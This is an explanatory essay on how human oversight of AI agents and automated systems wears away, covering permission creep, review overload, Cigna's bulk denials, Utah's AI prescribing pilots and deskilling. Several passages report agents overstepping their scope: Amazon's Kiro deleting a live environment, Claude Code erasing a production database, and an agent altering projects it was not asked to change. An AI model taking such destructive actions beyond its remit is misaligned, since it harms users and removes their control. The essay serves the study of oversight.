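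Sampling therefore suits harms that are small, frequent and reversible. For example, a system might deduct the wrong amount and underpay thousands of claims by $30 each. Once a reviewer finds one of these claims, the office can search for the rest, pay the difference and fix the rule. The office has to do that search, because correcting only the sampled claim would leave nearly all of the harm.

Sampling is a poor safeguard when a single action can cause serious damage, such as deleting a hospital's records. A 2.5% chance of catching the action is almost no protection, and a sample drawn afterward cannot prevent it. An office can send every such action to a person and sample the rest. Some of the sample should be random, because reviewers who see only the cases the system marks as doubtful will miss errors in the cases it marks as confident.

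### Cigna's bulk denials

Reviewers can keep signing off on decisions even when they have no time to read them. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Under a system called PxDx, software picked out claims that did not match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

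At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, or the work of about 70 doctors for seven hours a day over the whole two months. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance, according to an article on the website of PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for public health insurance. Medical directors, the doctors who review claims for the company, complained that they could not do a good job in that time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

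But Cigna's doctors had not been reading these claims carefully before PxDx. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had found it less expensive to pay for cheaper tests. PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered. It expected to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and went ahead. Automation sped up existing decisions and also created many new ones, each of which needed a doctor's signature but saved too little to pay for a doctor to read the file.

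Patients could appeal a denial, and Cigna expected about 5% to do so. Appeals would therefore review the same share of denials as in the sampling example, but this sample was far from random because it consisted of the people most willing to fight over a bill. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

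The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors were not checking, but none of this shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A simple list can correctly identify a test that a plan does not cover, and a doctor who read the file might often have agreed with the denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care.

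Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs amend them. The judge allowed some plaintiffs to proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), this was because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the amended complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

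The case dates from 2023, but as of late August 2026 the California court had not decided whether the bulk denials were lawful. One of the three remaining plaintiffs withdrew that month (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later in August, the two sides reported that they had mostly finished producing documents and asked the court to make 29 October the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients as a class (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

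### Agents break one task into many actions

PxDx produced one decision per claim. An AI agent can take hundreds of actions to finish a single task, so the number of things to review grows even if the number of tasks does not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined individual actions, or tool calls, by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Some form of human involvement was present in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions).

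Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. To illustrate the first reason, which concerns capacity, suppose a simple task takes five actions and a complex one takes 200. A person would be involved in about four actions of the simple task and 134 of the complex one, leaving fewer than one action of the simple task and 66 of the complex one with no human involvement. The complex task would therefore have about 30 times as many actions with human involvement and about 100 times as many without it.

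Neither percentage strictly measures coverage. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each action by looking at that action alone, and "some form of human involvement" may mean much less than examining the action. But a customer may also have a reviewer later in the process whom Anthropic can't see.

In the same research, only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, reviewers with little time could check every irreversible action by looking at about eight in every thousand. But it is difficult to identify those eight before they happen, and many reversible actions can also do harm if nobody notices them for a month.

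### Supervision becomes a larger part of the job

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, which uses agents more heavily than almost any other. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the hours worked by interactive agents outnumbered employees' hours six to one. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. One of their measures is how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

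| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9% of the agents' output. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is presumably intermediate work that matters only if the result is wrong. But for these engineers, "a person reviews the agents' output" cannot mean that someone reads everything, as it still might in the marketing department.

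Employees have responded with what the company calls meta-work, which includes managing agents, writing standing instructions for them, building monitoring tools and checking their output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. Neely (2026) reports in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that the rise took six months. Hochstein puts the share among infrastructure staff at 29%.

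This is a share of sessions rather than of working hours, and it combines very different activities. Meta-work includes both building a tool to sort agents' requests and setting up an agent to review another agent's output, so the share may have risen while people checked less themselves and delegated more of the checking to machines. The figures also come from a single company that makes the agents and encourages its staff to use them. Ordinary firms may reach these numbers a few years later, or never.

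Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a human. That doesn't necessarily mean reviewers were severely overloaded, because, as Neely points out, the clock keeps running when an employee goes home for the night. The queue also behaves differently from a queue of insurance claims. A waiting agent makes no new requests until somebody answers, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents. Slow review therefore leaves machines idle instead of creating a growing backlog, which gives a company that wants more output a reason to let the agents continue without asking.

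Delays do more harm when important requests wait behind trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. An employee with a dozen agents has to open each request to find out whether it matters, which leaves less attention for the important ones.

### Code that waits for a reviewer

In software projects, a developer or an agent proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which someone can review before the project merges it. Agents now submit these in very large numbers. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) uses a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, or about 13 for each developer involved. Anthropic reports that the proportion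 of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Haider and Zimmermann call review a major bottleneck and cite a 2025 paper by Hassan and colleagues, which found that nearly 70% of agents' pull requests take longer to review, go unreviewed or are soon rejected. An unreviewed request is a sign of too little capacity, but a prompt rejection may mean that a reviewer did the job well.

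Reviewers also spend some of their effort on matters that have little to do with safety. Of the roughly 19,000 review comments that Haider and Zimmermann classified, about 22% concerned documentation or style, and 2.9% concerned security. These counts are only a rough guide to time spent, since one security comment may take an hour of thought. Even so, reviewers would have more time for other issues if the agents wrote tidier code.

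Other evidence suggests that review is not collapsing under the load. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then decided to review more of it.

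How reassuring this is depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for changes written by people. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. This is compatible with rising coverage, because projects could be assigning a person to more of the changes while each person looks less closely and catches a smaller share of the problems.

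The fall to 14% also describes only merged changes. It excludes pull requests that are still waiting and those their authors gave up on. A project with too few reviewers could therefore review every change it merges while its backlog grows, at least until its maintainers let some changes through without review.

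## How permissions widen until the human check disappears

A person with too many requests to read can also choose to receive fewer. With a coding agent, this may take one click, because the developer who answers the permission prompts can usually turn them off too.

Suppose a developer starts using an agent in January. It asks before every command, and she reads each one. After approving the project's test command 200 times, she clicks "don't ask again". By spring she lets the agent run commands without asking while she watches, and later while she answers email. In August the company that makes the agent loosens the default permissions for new sessions. A colleague who joins in September starts with roughly the permissions the developer ended up with, and may never get into the habit of reading commands.

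| Stage | Who decides | Evidence they have | What a person still checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action approved | The user, one action at a time | The command on the screen | Every action, before it happens |
| Standing exception | The user, often in the middle of a task | Memory of similar requests that did no harm | Actions outside the exception |
| Automatic approval with monitoring | The user or an administrator | A run of sessions without a visible accident | Whatever the user notices in time |
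| Changed default | The company that makes the agent | Tests, and records from many users | Whatever still reaches the user |

Supervision can end without any of these people deciding to end it. The developer decides that one command is harmless, and later that one session is routine. The company decides which default setting would suit most users. Each choice may be reasonable on the evidence available, and each becomes the starting point for the next. The colleague keeps the default without making a choice at all.

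### Standing rules cover more than the request behind them

In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" to run without approval. The user may only want to stop approving one test script, but the rule also covers any other Python program run this way, including one that deletes a folder or uploads a file of passwords.

Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which the company considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, only one or two users in a hundred had only narrow rules. The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

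A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its user never wanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects as well.

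More careful rules may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved each action or left the review to an AI model. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed those decisions until the agent was about to act. Across the experiment, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

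### From personal settings to a new default

Users let AI agents run without manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic reports that among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users did so over 40% of the time.

Part of this rise may come from differences between the users who stayed and those who left. Anthropic published the figures in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day since signing up. Such heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from the beginning. Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and thinks it suggests that trust grew steadily. It adds that some people may have been adjusting the product to suit them, since it asked for approval of every action by default.

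Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. Auto mode replaces permission prompts with the automated check from the company's experiment. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

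Anthropic made this change openly. It announced the change, published its reasons and let users switch back. For some users, the change also added a check. Auto mode ignores standing rules as broad as the Python one, and it puts an automated check on sessions that would otherwise have started with every check bypassed. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tiring of the prompts and moving towards bypassing the checks entirely. An AI system is more likely to stop a bad command than no check at all, though how well it does the job is a separate question.

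Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use), but under the new default, users have to recognise such a change and choose to step in. Manual approval prompted them whether or not they had recognised the change as important.

There is less evidence for the October extension than for the August one, because the published data come only from Claude Code. Anthropic pointed out in February that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test, compare and review the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

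### Experienced users interrupt more often

Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision. In the same data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. If experience had only made users inattentive, the rate should have fallen.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, meaning they let the agent act, then step in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because these would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

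The interruption rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, so some of the rise comes from switching the prompts off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And because the rate is measured per turn, it can rise even if users interrupt less often per minute. If new users' turns last one minute and experienced users' turns last two, then in 100 minutes of work new users would interrupt five times in 100 turns, while experienced users would interrupt 4.5 times in 50 turns.

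People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Like the reasons in the survey by Wu and colleagues, these mostly concern whether the work is going well. Even someone who notices a command that deletes a database may be too late to stop it, because the deletion can finish in seconds.

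Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening in their AI agent's work 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction or because they were watching it less closely, and the drop alone does not show which.

Outside Anthropic, 69.2% of the practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some must have chosen both answers, presumably with different tasks in mind. In the usage data in *AI Agent Autonomy*, published by jellyfishresearch, more than 80% of long-running turns also had little supervision. Experienced users do seem to keep supervising the direction of the work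 at least some of the time, but these figures cannot show whether they would catch a dangerous action.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

People usually relax a check because nothing has gone wrong. The best-known study of how this can end in disaster is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

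Engineers had known about damage to the rings for years. The joint's design did not allow for any erosion by hot gas, but they found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and concluded that the ring could lose even more material and still hold, so the flights continued. The damage was worse on later flights, and on some, gas leaked past the first ring. Each time, engineers and managers found reasons to consider the joint safe, including that there was a second ring behind the first.

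The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When a group departs from its own standard and no harm follows, it comes to see the departure as normal. It then judges the next, larger departure against this new standard. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. They could not prove that a booster joint would fail, and managers overruled them.

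In Vaughan's account, people largely followed NASA's procedures for assessing risk, and those procedures produced the decision to launch. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Someone who looks only for rule-breaking would therefore miss how the decision came about. They would also miss the process when a developer widens an agent's permissions, because she chooses only settings that the product offers.

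Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who was concerned about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and eventually "stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. NASA's engineers had damaged rings to examine after a flight, but a developer who approves a risky command without reading it usually gets no sign that anything was wrong, so she has even less reason to reconsider.

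### What 300 uneventful runs can show

It is a mistake to treat the absence of accidents as proof of safety, and simple arithmetic shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an agent causes serious harm in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that n runs all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, this gives

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

An agent that does serious harm in 1 of every 100 runs on average has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an accident, and an agent with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. So 300 uneventful runs by themselves show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. The real rate may be far lower. For other numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number gives a good approximation of this upper limit, except when the number is small.

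| Runs without an accident | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The space shuttle Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th launch. The 24 earlier flights had all brought their crews home, but that record was still compatible with losing about one flight in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, heard risk estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. To support the managers' figure, a flight record would have needed some 300,000 launches without a loss.

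A personal record with an agent is just as misleading. If 1,000 developers each run an agent 300 times, and its true failure rate is 0.1%, about 740 of them will never see an accident, and the agent will seem perfectly safe to them. The company that makes it would see about 300 accidents in the 300,000 runs, if it could recognise them. The company can therefore judge much better than any one user when a check has become unnecessary, but it may also gain from removing the check, since prompts annoy customers.

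The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new version of the model, a harder task or a different computer can break that assumption. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the tool erased the live site, including a database that held years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. Even hundreds of successful runs on the old laptop would have been little help in predicting this failure. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and later wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

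Another weakness of a record built up under supervision is that it measures the agent and the reviewer together. If the developer refused three dangerous commands during those 300 runs, the agent alone would have caused up to three accidents. When deciding whether to remove the check, she should count each refusal as a failure by the agent. If she remembers only that nothing bad happened, she will overestimate how safe the agent is without her review.

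### Whether competition forces people out

Even a manager who understands these numbers may feel unable to act on them if competitors have stopped checking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, institutions will depend on people less. An organisation that keeps people in its decisions will be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so it will fall behind or remove people too. People could lose control of their institutions in this way without any AI system seizing power.

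The pressure to drop a human check depends on who pays for errors. Suppose a check costs an insurer $4 per claim and catches one serious error in every 1,000 claims. If each error costs the insurer $500, the check saves it only $0.50 per claim, so dropping the check makes business sense and may also be the right decision. If each error instead costs a customer $10,000 that they can't recover, the check prevents $10 of harm per claim and is clearly worth having, but the insurer still saves $4 per claim by dropping it. A competitor that drops the check can also charge less.

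Coding agents show some of this pressure. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. However, the developers who adopt it may already have been more productive. David Loker, a vice-president at the code review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan that an increase in output is very easy to measure, but its consequences are not. A firm that compares itself with its rivals will therefore notice the benefits of dropping a check long before the harms.

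Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, makes a similar forecast in a calmer tone. He considers the erosion of oversight "just a matter of time" because the economic and legal system rewards people who build machines that outperform humans. But he expects people to stop checking the machines because their checks have become redundant. Nobody expects an accountant to verify a pocket calculator by hand, and directors could likewise meet their duties by making sure that the machine still does better than a person, which requires someone to keep measuring its performance.

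Critics dispute that competition must lead to a loss of control. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Kulveit and his co-authors that he doubted this outcome if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its operators intend. People could then use AI systems to protect their interests, including by warning them that they were losing influence. The disagreement is partly about whether people would act on such a warning if doing so were expensive. Greenblatt's reply concerns control over society as a whole and doesn't rule out that a particular clerk or doctor might stop checking anything.

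Another objection is that autonomy does not automatically grow with ability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent can still ask before it deletes anything. Any one developer can make that choice, but Kulveit and his co-authors are concerned with what happens to a developer who makes it when others do not. The objection is stronger when a regulator can impose the same choice on everyone, because then no firm loses customers to competitors that skip the human check.

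Failures also cost money, so supervision sometimes helps a firm compete. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence, and found that the same degree of autonomy could be healthy in one organisation and harmful in another. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that trustworthiness depends on the fit between an agent's authority and the checks that support it, because too few checks create risk and too many create friction. If so, a firm can become more competitive by removing checks that achieve little, but less competitive if it removes one it needs.

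Competition probably makes human supervision harder to keep in many industries, but the evidence does not show that it makes withdrawing supervision inevitable. With coding agents, individual users' impatience would be enough to produce most of the standing rules that Anthropic counted, even without competition. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

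### A schedule for reducing review

An organisation can also plan the whole sequence in advance. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. The last column of the table below applies the earlier calculation to each stage, assuming physicians find no errors.

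| Patients | What a physician does | Highest error rate still compatible at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The physicians go through much the same stages as the developer with the coding agent, from approving everything to checking afterwards and then to seeing only some of the cases. But the state and the company agreed on the stages in advance, so a tired or hurried physician cannot move to the next one early. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot's permission also expires 12 months after the service opens unless it is extended, whereas a standing rule in a developer's settings file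 stays there until somebody removes it.

Whether 100 patients are enough depends on how much harm an error could do. It may be tolerable for up to 3% of patients to get an unsuitable acne cream, especially if they can stop using it. The same rate would be alarming for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. The bounds also assume that the physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. A rare side effect might well not appear among 500 people.

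An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a stricter first stage. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe on its own, and physicians then review a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a clean record with one kind of drug is weak evidence about another. If the system makes no errors in the 250 renewals for a class, the upper limit on its error rate for that class is 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

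Publishing a plan also allows outsiders to object to it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A developer's choice of "don't ask again" is unlikely to prompt a similar exchange, since usually nobody else knows about it.

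A good rule for reducing review specifies both how many patients the system must handle before each reduction and what results would stop or reverse it. If physicians correct eight of the first 100 prescriptions, review should continue at the same level even though the system has reached 100 patients. Someone should decide how many corrections are too many before the first patient arrives, when there is no waiting list or successful launch to create pressure for a looser limit.

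### Amazon's Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, failed after engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to it. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and given the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, which AWS would normally have required.

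Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

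The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere within Amazon.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Both say the agent had more access than it should have had. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same system, but an engineer fixing a small problem might never have considered deleting the whole environment, or might have hesitated before doing it. Amazon's defence is also consistent with the way permissions widen in general. If nobody expected the engineer's access to be so broad, then nobody had knowingly decided to let an agent delete the system without a second opinion.

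Kiro requests approval by default, but Amazon's public statements leave open whether the engineer had switched these requests off, which would mean there was no human check, or had received one and approved it, which would mean the check failed.

After the incident, Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. This puts a second person back into the process. How much that person can prevent depends on what they review, because someone who approves an engineer's access may never see the commands an agent later runs with it.

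Accounts differ on whether Amazon added another human check a few months later. In March 2026 its shopping website suffered four serious incidents in one week. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve changes made with AI assistance. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI had not written the code in any of them. Yet *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice-president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. He also acknowledged that the company had not yet fully established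 safeguards for using generative AI.

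## How people and organisations lose the ability to take over

An organisation can restore a missing approval step within days, but restoring people's ability to do the work themselves takes much longer. Oversight depends on that ability. An adjuster who has forgotten how to assess a claim will have trouble spotting a wrong assessment, and a manager who switches the system off needs someone who can do the work instead.

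### Why practice disappears with the routine work

In her 1983 paper on automation, Bainbridge explained how operators in factories and aircraft lose the ability to take over. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. To take over, an operator has to control the process by hand and work out what has gone wrong. People learn both skills by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.

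An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching screens may handle the controls like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because a swinging needle could come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

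Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge adds that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what works, so classroom teaching is a poor replacement. And people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

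Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment, and gives no figures for how quickly operators get worse. How well it applies also depends on which cases the machine leaves to people. Suppose an adjuster in the imaginary insurance office used to decide 4,000 claims a year, of which 80 were difficult. If the AI system takes the easy ones, the adjuster still practises on the 80 difficult claims and has more time for each, but no longer sees the ordinary claims every day, which makes strange ones harder to spot. If the system takes the difficult claims as well, the adjuster gets no practice until the system breaks down. The operators she had in mind were closer to the second situation, though she noted that frequent alarms would keep them in practice.

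Some operators apparently preferred to do the work themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Taking over without a current picture

Even a highly skilled operator needs situation awareness, the psychologists' term for knowing what is going on at the moment. Someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has been doing and has a sense of what it will do next. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this knowledge. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act before they have it. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody notices it getting worse until it is beyond control.

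On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on his rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the Airbus A330 climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall, and about three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

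The aircraft was in normal level flight when the autopilot disconnected, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. A pilot who had been flying by hand would at least have known which nose angle and engine power had kept it level just before. This crew had to work out what was happening from a burst of alarms and conflicting instrument readings. The stall warning became misleading because it stopped when the measured speed was too low for the computer to treat as valid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

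French investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. It is therefore hard to say how much of the disaster came from the crew not understanding the situation and how much from lack of practice, but these are separate problems. An excellent programmer who takes over from a coding agent after three hours may still not know which files it has changed or why. Unlike a pilot, she can usually pause and read through the changes.

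### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

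The centres introduced the tool in November and December 2021, as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

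Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so any extra adenomas they missed were probably mostly less dangerous ones. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to rule out a modest change.

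In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and the fall in detection remained, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

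The AI-assisted examinations are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the tool on, compared with 22.4% with it off and 28.4% before they had it. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. However, an earlier randomised trial found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors had become worse only when the tool was off, their rate with it on should have risen above 28.4%. A change in the patients would explain why it did not, but so would a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

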